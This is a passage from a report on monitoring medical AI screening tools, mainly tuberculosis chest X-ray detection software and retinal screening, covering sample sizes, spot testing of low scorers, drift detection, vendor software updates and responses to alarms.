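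This is good evidence that the software was not failing across the whole network. But even with no misses among 146 cases, the true share of missed cases could be as high as about 2%. The researchers estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. If it missed 2% of cases, it would have missed about 450 others.

The audit provides much less information about any one site. The 146 severe cases average about three per site over four and a half years. If the software had missed all three at one site, its overall sensitivity would have fallen by only about two percentage points, well within the confidence interval. Even if it detected only half of a site's severe cases, it would have a one in eight chance of detecting all three in the sample. A rise in false alarms would be easier to detect. The average site contributed about 84 gradable photographs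 without severe disease, so a fall in specificity from 96% to 80% would increase its false alarms from three to 17.

A temporary failure could also go unnoticed, because each quarter's sample contained only about eight severe cases and the paper pools results from the whole period. The paper came out in March 2025, 20 months after the last photograph was taken. Google and Aravind may have seen each quarter's results much sooner, but other clinics that use the software could not.

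The accuracy figures also leave out the photographs that were hardest to grade. The ophthalmologists judged 596 (13.1%) ungradable for retinopathy, and nobody knows how many of those patients had severe disease. The auditors dropped any photograph on which the three graders could not reach a consensus. The software rejected 947 photographs and referred those patients, including at least 351 whose images experts could read. It failed to refer 3.7% of people with sight-threatening disease, a wider group that includes people with swelling at the centre of the retina.

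Ophthalmologists made at least 13,600 separate gradings for the audit, a process the paper describes as costly. Few programmes could repeat it, and doing so would still not show whether a particular clinic had a problem.

### How many cases a check needs

A monitoring check can use fewer than the 138 cases needed for a local validation, but its estimate of sensitivity will be less precise. The table shows, for each number of cases, how uncertain the estimate is when a tool catches 90% of them and how many people a programme would have to examine to find that many. The prevalence figures are for the seven-country clinic study, severe retinopathy at Aravind, and tuberculosis in the village example.

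| People with the disease | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | People to examine at 22.8% prevalence | At 3.7% | At 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 44 | 270 | 1,430 |
| 30 | 74–97% | 132 | 811 | 4,290 |
| 138 | 84–94% | 605 | 3,730 | 19,700 |
| 300 | 86–93% | 1,320 | 8,110 | 42,900 |

A village tuberculosis programme would have to test more than 20,000 people to find as many cases as the Aravind audit included. This would cost about $270,000 at $13 per Xpert test, the price used in WHO's calibration toolkit.

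Most programmes therefore cannot measure sensitivity every month, but a monthly check can still detect a large failure. If a tool that used to catch 90% of cases catches only four of the next ten, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. Programmes can estimate sensitivity properly by combining their monthly results over a year or more.

### Spot tests of people with low scores

Routine Xpert results come from people who score above the software's threshold, so they cannot show how many cases the software misses. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a project in the Philippines that raised its qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68. The estimated share of missed cases rose from 4.4% to 10.0%, but the project had rarely tested people with low scores, so neither figure includes most of the people the software could have missed.

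The Ugandan estimates of Sung and colleagues were so uncertain because of the low scorers. A programme can reduce this uncertainty by giving Xpert tests to a random sample of that group. In 3,000 such tests, it could expect about three positive results if the true rate was 0.1% and nine if it was 0.3%. The last column of the table applies each result to the Ugandan programme at a threshold of 0.1.

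| Positive results in 3,000 spot tests | 95% confidence interval for the rate among low scorers | Sensitivity this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.12% | 88–100% |
| 3 | 0.02–0.29% | 75–98% |
| 9 | 0.14–0.57% | 61–87% |

The intervals for three and nine positives overlap, so 3,000 tests may not be enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth, though about 10,000 would be. Still, 3,000 are enough to rule out a disastrously high rate, and finding no positives would be very reassuring. The Ugandan teams screened about 2,400 people a month, of whom roughly 2,000 scored below 0.1. Testing one in eight of that low-scoring group would give 3,000 results in a year and cost about $39,000.

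The software or a random number list has to choose who gets a spot test, because nurses will tend to pick people who cough, and the rate will come out too high. Staff should also record how many of the chosen people cannot produce sputum. In Uganda, 90% of those asked could produce it, but they all had scores above the threshold, and people with clear lungs may find it harder.

Spot tests also give only a minimum count of cases, because Xpert misses some disease. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, a study of people who shared a household with a tuberculosis patient, intensive sputum testing found 23 people with the disease, of whom a single routine Xpert test had detected only seven. Xpert may miss a smaller share of cases among people who come to a clinic because they are ill, but spot tests with no positives would still not rule out tuberculosis.

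### Weighting a sample with extra doubtful scores

People who score just below the threshold are more likely to be ill than those with the lowest scores, so a programme may want to test more of them. It can do this without biasing its estimate if it chooses people at random within each band of scores and then weights the results. If band h contains N_h people, and x_h of the n_h people tested there have a positive result, then

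estimated cases = Σ N_h × x_h / n_h

Suppose a programme with a threshold of 0.5 screens 10,000 people.

| Score | People | Tested | Weight | Positive | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 500 | 500 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.49 | 1,200 | 400 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,300 | 830 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,730 | | 65 | 82 |

The software flagged 60 of an estimated 82 cases, a sensitivity of 73%. Without the weights, the programme would report 60 of 65, or 92%.

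The single positive result in the lowest band counts as ten people in the estimate. If that band had no positive results, the estimated sensitivity would be 83%, and if it had two, 65%. Allowing for chance in that band alone, the sensitivity could be from about 47% to 83%.

For this reason, a programme should not put all its spot tests just below the threshold, although it would find more patients there. The estimate is most precise when the number of tests in each band is proportional to

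N_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

where p_h is the share of people in the band who have the disease. In the example, this would put about 870 of the 1,230 spot tests in the lowest band, close to the 830 in the table. A programme that mainly wants to find patients should shift tests towards the middle band, and one that mainly wants to know its sensitivity should not.

Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of weighted random testing. They cite Lesotho's national survey, which did not use it and where prevalence estimates ranged from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on how untested participants were handled. A statistical model can fill in some of the missing results. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* analysed X-rays from 61,848 people in Kenya's 2016 survey, only 14.5% of whom had had a sputum test. Its model inferred each untested person's probable status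 from symptoms, earlier tuberculosis and a clinical officer's reading of the X-ray. The resulting estimate of CAD4TB's specificity was 83.3% at 95% sensitivity. That is much better than CAD4TB did in the community studies described earlier, but without tests in people with low scores, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the model's assumptions.

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, combines a few test results with predictions for everyone else. The programme adds up the predicted cases among everyone screened, then corrects the total using the average prediction error in the people it tested. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to sensitivity, specificity and AUC. In its simulations, each of 50,000 records had at least a 20% chance of having a known answer, far more than a clinic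 could manage. The method is also likely to help least among people with low scores, because the predictions do little to identify the few who are ill and the correction still depends on a handful of positive tests.

### Indicators that need no expert

A clerk can count several things every month without knowing who has the disease, but different causes can change the same count. In this made-up example, a clinic X-rays 1,000 people a month, and Xpert correctly identifies everyone with tuberculosis among those referred. The software normally has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

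| What happened | People referred | Positive Xpert tests | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal month, 5% prevalence | 235 | 45 (19%) | 5 |
| Prevalence rises to 8% | 256 | 72 (28%) | 8 |
| An update lowers scores (sensitivity 70%, specificity 92%) | 111 | 35 (32%) | 15 |
| A new X-ray machine raises scores (sensitivity 94%, specificity 64%) | 389 | 47 (12%) | 3 |
| More patients have faint disease (sensitivity 70%) | 225 | 35 (16%) | 15 |
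| Prevalence falls to 4% | 228 | 36 (16%) | 4 |

The share of positive tests rises both when tuberculosis becomes more common and when the software becomes too strict. The referral rate distinguishes the two, because it rises when tuberculosis is more common and falls by half when the software is too strict. No count in the table distinguishes fainter disease from rarer disease, although the software misses almost four times as many people when the disease is fainter. Staff could tell these apart by spot-testing people the software did not flag. In 400 such tests, they would find about eight cases if the disease had become fainter and two if it had become rarer.

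The distribution of scores gives an earlier warning than the referral rate, since scores can drift for some time before many people cross the threshold. A programme can record the median score and the share of people in each score band. However, a rise in disease changes these figures in much the same way as a machine that produces whiter images.

For retinal cameras, the most useful measure is the share of ungradable images, which staff can calculate the same day. It rises when the lens is dirty, the operator is new or a blind is broken, but also when more of the patients are older. At Aravind, the software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. If the share of people over 60 rose from a third to 60%, the ungradable share would rise from about 21% to 25% even if nothing was wrong with the camera. Staff also cannot use this measure to detect the fault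 found in Moga, where the software accepted photographs it should have rejected.

The override rate is the share of the tool's results that staff do not follow. A rise may mean the tool has got worse or a new doctor distrusts it. A fall is even harder to interpret, because staff override less both when the tool improves and when they stop checking its results.

All of these counts should be kept separately for each site. In the study of Chinese clinics described below, software found 209 of 241 confirmed cases at township health centres but only 20 of 32 at county hospitals, a gap that is not visible in the overall figure of 84%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared separate and pooled monitoring of outputs in a simulated network of hospitals. Monitoring each hospital separately detected shifts better, by 1.4% to 10.3% on the F1 score,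 which accounts for both missed shifts and false alarms. Where a hospital had no reference data of its own, the best scheme scored only 74.3%, so its alarms would need checking.

### Detecting a shift from the images themselves

Much recent work tries to monitor tools without labels, which are the right answers for each image. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares two approaches on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. One compares a tool's recent scores with its scores on a reference set. The other compares the images themselves, after a neural network has reduced each to a short list of numbers.

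The two approaches were good at detecting different changes. Comparing scores worked well for changes in prevalence, while comparing images detected fewer than half of them. But comparing scores detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among people having chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, it detected a change of scanner 25% of the time, compared with at least 80% for most versions of the image comparison.

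The researchers therefore combined the two, and added a step that addresses the confusion between more disease and different images:

1. Estimate the new prevalence from the tool's scores.
2. Resample the reference images so that they have the same prevalence.
3. Compare the recent images with the resampled ones. If they no longer differ, the cause is a change in prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed.

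With 500 recent images, this method correctly identified a change in prevalence 85% of the time and a change of equipment 89% of the time, on average. When both happened at once, it needed 1,000 images to reach 85%. It needs at most 2,000 reference images, and the code is public. The neural network that worked best in several tests was trained on ordinary photographs, so a programme would not have to train its own.

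A clinic that X-rays 500 people a month could in principle have an analyst in the national programme run this check monthly. But the researchers simulated changes in prevalence by resampling one collection, so the extra cases looked like the existing ones. A real rise in tuberculosis may also bring in people at a different stage of the disease. The method also cannot show whether a change comes from a new machine or new patients, or whether it has made the tool less accurate. A change in the share of women, for example, may be harmless.

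### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other researchers try to estimate accuracy directly from a model's confidence scores. If the scores were true probabilities, the average score of the people the model flagged would equal the share of them who have the disease. CAD scores are far from true probabilities. In Uganda, 23.7% of people tested after a qXR score of 0.9 or more had a positive Xpert result, whereas a method that treated the scores as probabilities would predict more than 90%.

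Better methods first use labelled images to estimate how confidence relates to accuracy. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these methods on three large collections of chest X-rays, for three conditions that did not include tuberculosis. The accuracy estimates were wrong by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection and about five points on images from the other collections.

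To make the task harder, the researchers then trained a model on X-rays in which two white bars usually appeared alongside the disease, so that it partly learned to look for the bars. When they changed how often the bars matched the disease, the model's accuracy fell, and the estimates fell too little to match it. A clinic might have a similar problem with a model that had learned to associate one hospital's markings with illness. All of the methods also performed poorly when prevalence changed, which is the change a tuberculosis programme is most likely to see.

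A newer tool, MOVAL, gives better estimates of accuracy but not of the measures a clinic needs. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two sets of everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions from seven institutions. Its average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 8.1 for AUC, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value. With a typical error of 16 points in sensitivity, a clinic cannot tell a tool that catches 90% of cases from one that catches 75%. Accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is much easier to estimate but nearly useless for a rare disease, because at 0.7% prevalence, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.3% accurate.

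Li and colleagues advise checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe, or when the disease is rare and the positive predictive value matters. For now, a programme can reasonably use these methods to choose which site to check next, but not to exempt a site from checking.

### Getting more from the available experts

For tuberculosis, Xpert can replace most expert checks, but it can miss the disease in people with high CAD scores. In the household study, 30–35% of the people flagged by CAD but negative on a routine test turned out to have tuberculosis, either after more intensive testing or later on. Almost all the others had a history of tuberculosis. Testing a second sputum sample from such people would therefore also improve the estimate of the software's false alarms.

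Two members of a remote panel can grade each retinal photograph independently, without seeing the software's result, and a third can decide when they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of photographs, this takes 2.2 gradings per photograph, compared with three if all three members graded every one. The programme should send the panel mostly photographs that the software cleared, because people whom the software refers get an expert examination if they attend the eye clinic, and the programme can ask the clinic for the results. At Aravind, about one in 200 of the photographs that the software did not flag for sight-threatening disease showed it, so a sample of 600 such photographs would contain about three that showed the disease.

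Under selective human review, experts read only the images the software flags. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, worked out what this would save at seven county hospitals and 32 township health centres in Yichang, China. They ran a Chinese product, JF CXR-1, on X-rays taken of 93,319 patients between 2022 and 2024, and checked the results against confirmed diagnoses in the national tuberculosis register. The software flagged 229 of the 273 confirmed cases. Radiologists' original reports mentioned tuberculosis in only 70, all of which the software also flagged.

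| Software's score | X-rays | Confirmed cases | X-rays per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 4,618 | 189 | 24 |
| 0.56 to 0.75 | 3,074 | 23 | 134 |
| 0.44 to 0.56 | 2,995 | 11 | 272 |
| 0.35 to 0.44 | 2,828 | 6 | 471 |
| 0.35 or below, not flagged | 79,804 | 44 | 1,814 |

Reading only the flagged X-rays would reduce the radiologists' work by 85.5%. Reading only those scoring above 0.75 would reduce it by 95% and still include 189 cases. However, radiologists might not recognise all the cases in the X-rays they read. They had already seen all of these X-rays and missed 159 of the cases the software flagged, so reading only the flagged X-rays could find anywhere from 70 to 229 cases. Jiang and colleagues did not test how radiologists would respond to the flags. The software's maker helped to fund the study.

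Selective review also creates a gap in monitoring, because nobody looks at the unflagged X-rays. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article on software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, suggests having radiologists read a random sample of them. This could reveal missed tumours or fractures, but it would probably have revealed no missed tuberculosis in Yichang, where radiologists had read all 79,804 unflagged X-rays and recognised none of the 44 cases. Sputum tests are the better check for tuberculosis.

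A district programme could find some missed cases cheaply by using a method from the Yichang study, which matched the register with X-rays from the six months before each diagnosis. Every month, the programme could list new patients whom the software had recently cleared. The list would omit people who did not come back and get a diagnosis, and some of those listed may have fallen ill after the X-ray. When the study shortened the window to three months, the share of cases that the software had flagged rose from 83.9% to 86.6%.

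A programme can use a fixed set of test images to check whether its software has changed. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* built a library of X-rays with Xpert results to compare products, and a programme can use a similar library to compare versions. It can also run the same 200 images through its software every week. Because the images never change, a different score means that someone has changed the software or its settings. This check takes a few minutes, needs no expert, and would expose an update that a manufacturer had made on its own server without telling anyone. It cannot detect a change in the clinic's patients or a fault in its X-ray machine.

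Other models can also check a diagnostic AI's results. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain and compared them with a commercial product on 2,919 scans. The product was wrong on 592 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these, but also on 848 scans where the product was right.

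The checkers were least useful for missed cases, which a clinic most needs to catch. All five agreed with the product in 21 of the 60 cases where it missed a bleed (35%), compared with 117 of its 532 false alarms (22%). When 5% of scans showed bleeding, checking the product's negative results raised too many false alarms to be useful. Checking its positive results worked much better, but a tuberculosis programme already has Xpert to do this. Training the five models also took more than 18,000 scans. A district could instead run a second commercial product on the X-rays its main one clears, and give some of its spot tests to people on whom the two disagree. It would have to treat these people as a separate band with its own weight.

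To monitor the accuracy of a consultation checker, a doctor has to review a sample of visits. The sample should include visits with a green tick as well as visits with red alerts.

### A monthly schedule for one programme

In this example, a programme screens 2,400 people a month at four fixed sites of equal size. As in the Ugandan study, 17% of people score above the threshold, 90% of those produce sputum, and 5.3% of the tests are positive. That makes about 370 routine Xpert tests a month, with 19 or 20 positive results.

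| When | What staff do | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Run 200 stored X-rays through the software | Any score has changed |
| Every day | Test a random one in eight people below the threshold, about 250 a month | Three or more positive results in a quarter |
| Month end, each site | Count the share of people referred | Below 12% or above 22% |
| Month end, each site | Count the X-rays with no valid score, usually about 2% | Above 4% |
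| Month end, all sites | Count the share of routine Xpert tests that are positive | Below 2% or above 9% |
| Month end, each site | Count the times staff departed from the referral rule | None, or twice the usual number |
| Month end, all sites | Match new patients in the tuberculosis register with X-rays from the past six months | Three or more unflagged patients from one site in a quarter |
| Month end, half a day | A remote radiologist reads up to 50 X-rays: unflagged patients from the register, high scorers with negative tests, and X-rays with no valid score | The same fault in three or more |

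The radiologist reviews these X-rays to explain errors, not to measure how common they are, so the sample does not have to be random.

The limits for the three percentages come from a standard rule for quality control. With n people and a usual share p, the alarm goes off outside

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For referrals at a site with 600 people a month, the formula gives limits of 17% plus or minus 4.6 points. With nine such counts a month, chance alone would cause roughly one false alarm every three or four years. If the programme used two instead of three in the formula, it would have a false alarm in about a third of months, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. A clinic with only 100 patients a month would have limits of about 6% and 28%, so it should combine three months of data before judging.

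Real counts vary more than the formula allows. For example, a mobile team that moves from a market to a mining town will set off an alarm in its first week. After six months, the programme should compare the limits with its own records and widen them if counts in ordinary months keep crossing them. The limits for overrides and register matches are only starting points, since no study has established normal levels for either.

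The alarm for spot tests goes off at three or more positives in a quarter and is designed to catch a serious failure. If 0.1% of low scorers have tuberculosis, a quarter's 750 tests will set it off only about 4% of the time. If 1% have it, which would mean the software was missing more than half of all cases, the alarm will go off 98% of the time. It is much less reliable between those rates, going off in only about 39% of quarters at 0.3%, so the programme also needs the yearly total.

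Spot tests are the most expensive item, adding about $3,250 a month to the roughly $4,800 spent on routine tests. A programme that cannot afford this could do 100 spot tests a month for $1,300 and set the alarm at two positives in a quarter. This would still detect the serious failure in about 80% of quarters, with the same rate of false alarms. It would be too few tests to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, but far better than testing nobody below the threshold.

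When an alarm goes off, staff should first check whether the software still gives the stored X-rays the same scores. If the scores have changed, the cause is the software. If the scores are the same and only one site has a problem, staff should check its X-ray machine and how the operator positions patients. If every site has changed at once, a new patient group or a faulty batch of Xpert cartridges is more likely. During the investigation, the programme can lower the threshold as far as laboratory capacity allows and send everyone with symptoms for a test, whatever their score.

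## Managing software updates, faults and responsibility

CAD makers release new versions regularly, sometimes once a year, and keep the same product name. Makers of laboratory tests change their products less often and usually rename them, as when Xpert became Xpert Ultra. According to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, this matters because a new CAD version can behave like a different test. A programme that treats an update as routine maintenance may unintentionally change who gets tested.

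### The same X-rays read by two versions

Researchers compared versions 3.1 and 3.9 of INSIGHT CXR on X-rays from 2,708 people who attended mobile screening events in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, between 2019 and 2021 and had an Xpert Ultra result. Of these people, 280 had tuberculosis. Both versions read the same images, so any difference in the results came from the software.

The newer version gave much higher scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61 overall, from 0.76 to 0.89 in people with tuberculosis, and from 0.29 to 0.57 in people without it. The table shows what happens if a programme keeps its old threshold of 0.217 or raises it to 0.480.

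| | Version 3.1 at 0.217 | Version 3.9 at 0.217 | Version 3.9 at 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |
| Cases flagged | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| Cases missed | 27 | 10 | 27 |
| False alarms | 1,315 | 1,868 | 1,380 |
| People to test | 1,568 | 2,138 | 1,633 |

With the old threshold, the update adds 570 tests (36.4%) and finds 17 more cases, or about 34 tests per extra case. That seems acceptable under the Ugandan rule of 50. But a radiologist had chosen almost everyone in this sample for testing because their X-rays looked abnormal. The screening events had X-rayed about 30,000 people, most of whom never had a sputum test. If the new version also flagged more of those people, the real number of tests per extra case would be higher.

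The programme could also have found more cases without the update. Above 75% sensitivity, the two versions have almost the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, so lowering the old version's threshold would have had much the same effect. Staff would then have chosen the change themselves and could have checked with the laboratory first. A laboratory already at its limit of 30 tests a day would fall about 11 tests behind every day after a 36% rise in demand, or about 220 in a month of 20 working days.

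The update would have affected even a programme that kept the maker's default threshold of 0.50. At that threshold, the old version missed 26.4% of cases and the new one missed 10.4%.

Version 3.9 scored higher than version 3.1 on the usual measure, AUC (0.78 compared with 0.76). The gain was largest in men aged 55 and over with previous tuberculosis, for whom AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72. However, most of the improvement came at thresholds that would catch only 25–75% of cases, which few programmes would choose. At 90% sensitivity, the new version's specificity was slightly lower than the old one's, though the difference could be due to chance. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise an update as more accurate even if it saved a clinic no tests.

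### Earlier updates of CAD4TB and qXR

Other updates have had different effects. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions each of CAD4TB and qXR on X-rays from 12,890 people with symptoms in Dhaka, Bangladesh, a third of whom had tuberculosis.

| Update | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold | If the programme keeps the old threshold |
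|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT CXR 3.1 to 3.9, Vietnam | 0.217 to 0.480 | 45.8% to 43.2% | Many more tests, fewer missed cases |
| CAD4TB 6 to 7, Bangladesh | 62 to 50 | 61.4% to 72.8% | Fewer tests, more missed cases |
| qXR 2 to 3, Bangladesh | 61 to 60 | 66.8% to 74.2% | Fewer tests, about as many missed cases |

The CAD4TB update would have been the most dangerous to install without a check. At the old threshold of 62, the new version would have caught between 80% and 88% of cases instead of 90%. Staff would have seen fewer referrals and a higher share of positive tests, so they would probably have thought the update was a success. An update like Lunit's is easier to notice because it creates a queue at the laboratory.

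With qXR, a programme could have kept the same threshold and used fewer tests. But it could not have known this in advance, because a version's name or number does not show whether the scores have changed.

The benefit of an update also depends on the patients. Version 7 of CAD4TB was much more accurate than version 6 in Dhaka (AUC 0.903 versus 0.823), and Nzimande and colleagues found it significantly better in Lesotho and South Africa. Among people screened in rural South Africa, where most of those with tuberculosis had no symptoms, versions 5, 6 and 7 were about equally accurate. But a threshold of 40 would have sent 27% of them for testing with version 5, 46% with version 6 and 10% with version 7.

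### Testing an update before installing it

A programme can test an update before it takes effect only if the programme can postpone it. Software on a clinic's own laptop stays the same until someone installs a new version, whereas a maker can change software on its own server for every customer overnight. The Stop TB Partnership's practical guide for programmes, *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, lists easier updates as an advantage of cloud hosting. A programme's contract for a hosted product should therefore give it the right to delay updates.

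The delay in updating should last months rather than years. In Dhaka, staying with version 6 of CAD4TB would have meant 11 more false alarms for every 100 people without tuberculosis. An old version may also lack security fixes, and its accuracy can fall as patients and equipment change. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that this figure does not estimate how many medical tools will decline.

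The programme then needs to know what has changed. The researchers in Vietnam point out that an update to the software's speed or screen layout probably doesn't affect accuracy and can go ahead quickly. But they say that, so far, changes to the algorithm that affect accuracy have come to light only because programmes investigated for themselves. A useful notice from the maker would cover:

- the version number, the release date and whether the part that reads X-rays has changed;
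- how far scores move on a standard set of images, and the threshold the maker now recommends;
- the patients and X-ray machines on which the maker tested the new version;
- how long the old version will remain available.

The programme should check the maker's figures by running its own stored X-rays through both versions. It needs only the images to find a threshold that keeps its workload the same. If the old version refers 250 of 1,000 stored X-rays, the matching threshold is the new version's 250th-highest score. The Manila team used the same ranking method to match its radiologists. If the two versions still disagree about 100 of the 1,000 people at that threshold, their long-run referral rates should be within about two percentage points of each other. The X-rays have to come from everyone the programme screens, not just the people it tested.

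To keep sensitivity the same, the programme also needs Xpert results, but its routine records will make the new version look worse than it is because only people flagged by the old version were tested. Suppose 100 people have tuberculosis and each version flags 90 of them, but only 85 are flagged by both. The records contain the 90 cases that the old version flagged and omit the five that only the new version would have flagged. Sensitivity therefore appears to be 100% for the old version and 94% (85 of 90) for the new one. The Vietnamese comparison avoided this problem because a radiologist chose whom to test. However, the researchers say their collection is unsuitable for setting a programme's threshold because it includes so few people with normal X-rays.

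Running both versions side by side on new patients is fairer. Chen and colleagues recommend this before an update, with patients' care still based on the old version's results. A programme can learn more by testing everyone whom either version flags. For example, a programme that screens 2,400 people a month might find that each version flags 408 people, including 348 flagged by both. Testing the 60 people flagged only by the new version would cost an extra $780 at $13 per test. Cases that both versions miss remain unknown, but they don't affect which version finds more. With about 20 cases a month, the programme could not detect a small loss of sensitivity. If the new version missed six cases that the old one found and didn't find any others, that would be good reason to refuse the update.

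Chen and colleagues also advise checking that the laboratory has enough capacity, recording who approved the change and keeping a way to return to the old version. For programmes that cannot do all this, they suggest a smaller package of version records, monitoring of referral numbers, periodic random testing and agreed triggers for action. Nobody has yet tested either package as a whole, but each part guards against a problem that has already occurred or is easy to foresee. If a programme can do only one thing, it should probably compare the old and new versions on stored X-rays, which takes an afternoon and would have exposed the shifts in both INSIGHT CXR and CAD4TB.

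After the switch, problems show up first in the referral rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers introduced software at two screening services and reviewed its recall rates after about two weeks. The software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target. After the researchers reset the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The mix of women varied so much from week to week that they found gradual changes hard to detect.

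A tuberculosis programme can look for the more sudden change in referral rate that an update causes. If four sites together screen 1,200 people in two weeks and normally refer 17%, the rate should vary by chance only between about 14% and 20%. An increase like the one in Vietnam would take it to 23%. The same increase might go unnoticed at a single site with 300 people, where the rate could rise almost as high by chance. If the programme tries the update at one site first, it should compare that site's rate with the other sites' as well as with its own past.

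The software inside the imaging machine needs a version record too. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested AI models for breast ultrasound after an update to the scanner's software. Two models did better on the new images and one did worse. Stored X-rays cannot reveal such an effect because they date from before the update. The programme would have to compare scores from the weeks before and after the update.

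### Updates to hosted language models

A consultation checker such as AI Consult depends on a model that another company runs. The company can retire a version when it chooses, and a clinic cannot keep a copy. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, so its results, including the reassuring ones on safety, apply to that model with Penda's prompt. A clinic that adopts a newer model may well get better advice, but it will not have trial evidence for that model.

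Clinics can still compare versions on stored notes. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so staff should first run the old model twice on the same notes to see how often its answers change. In a made-up example, the old model's alert colour differs between the two runs in 20 of 400 consultations, and the new model's colour differs from the old one's in 80. A doctor can then read those 80 instead of all 400, which takes less than seven hours at five minutes each. The doctor should also read some of the consultations where the two models gave the same colour, in case both missed the same errors.

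Past mistakes make good test cases. The first version of Penda's tool misread the abbreviation FGC and treated an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude as abnormal. A new model should get both right before clinical officers use it. A clinic should repeat these tests whenever it changes the prompt.

The share of consultations with a red alert serves much the same purpose as the referral rate for CAD. If a new model doubles that share, alerts will interrupt officers twice as often, and officers may start to dismiss them without reading them. If the share halves, the model may have become more precise or may be missing errors, and only a doctor's review of green-ticked visits can show which.

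A clinic cannot return to the old version once the provider has retired it, so it needs to know the retirement date and finish testing a replacement well before then. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own server and keep the same version for as long as it likes. That would require a powerful computer and someone to maintain it, so it is more realistic for a national programme or a large network than for a single clinic.

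### Responding to an alarm

Once staff have confirmed that an alarm is not due to chance or a clerical error, the right response depends on the cause.

| What staff find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Stored X-rays get different scores, but in nearly the same order | Set a new threshold or return to the old version |
| Stored X-rays get the same scores, but one site's scores have moved | Fix the X-ray machine, and use a temporary threshold for that site |
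| The software misses many cases in one group | Test that group whatever the score |
| The software misses many cases in every group, and a lower threshold would flag almost everyone | Stop using the score and choose whom to test in another way |

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of AI for kidney disease, recommends a similar progression from simple adjustments to retraining. Clinics usually cannot retrain commercial software, but they can send the evidence to the maker instead. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises finding the cause before any retraining. It also recommends setting two thresholds in advance, one for investigating the tool and one for suspending it. The second threshold matters most in a clinic where a junior nurse is the first to see the problem, because she can then stop the software without having to argue that the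 problem is serious enough.

Restricting the software to some groups can be a good permanent policy as well as a response to a fault. Chen and colleagues argue that a low CAD score should never delay testing in someone with HIV who needs it. They cite an advanced-HIV clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, where qXR at a threshold of 0.5 flagged only 58 of 116 people diagnosed with tuberculosis. Laboratory tests confirmed only 24 of those diagnoses, so the figure is not a proper measure of sensitivity, but it is not reassuring. WHO already recommends a molecular test on a respiratory sample together with a urine test for people with HIV who have symptoms, screen positive, are seriously ill or have advanced disease.

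The software saves so few tests among people with previous tuberculosis that there is reason to bypass it for them. Chen and colleagues describe two products with specificities of only 22–24% in this group at close to 90% sensitivity. Out of 100 such people without active disease, the software would flag about 77. Testing everyone with previous tuberculosis would therefore take about 23 more tests for every 100 people without active disease, and would find the cases that the software misses.

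Stopping the software altogether is safe only if the clinic has a good substitute. The table is based on the earlier example of a clinic where 228 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis. We assume that a fault has reduced the software's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, and that Xpert detects every case tested.

| What the clinic does | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses working software | 437 | 205 | 23 |
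| Keeps using the faulty software | 392 | 160 | 68 |
| Has a clinician read the X-rays (70% sensitivity, 60% specificity) | 469 | 160 | 68 |
| Gives the usual 437 tests to patients at random | 437 | 100 | 128 |
| Tests everyone | 1,000 | 228 | 0 |

If the clinic has 1,000 cartridges, it should switch the software off and test everyone. If it has only its usual supply, switching the software off would not find more sick people even with a clinician who can read X-rays. Without one, the clinic would miss 60 more people than it does with the faulty software. Using CAD scores to choose whom to test is better than choosing at random as long as the software flags a larger share of sick people than of all patients. Here it flags 70% of sick people and 39% of all patients. A clinic that keeps faulty software running should tell its staff about the fault so that they do not treat a low score as reassurance.

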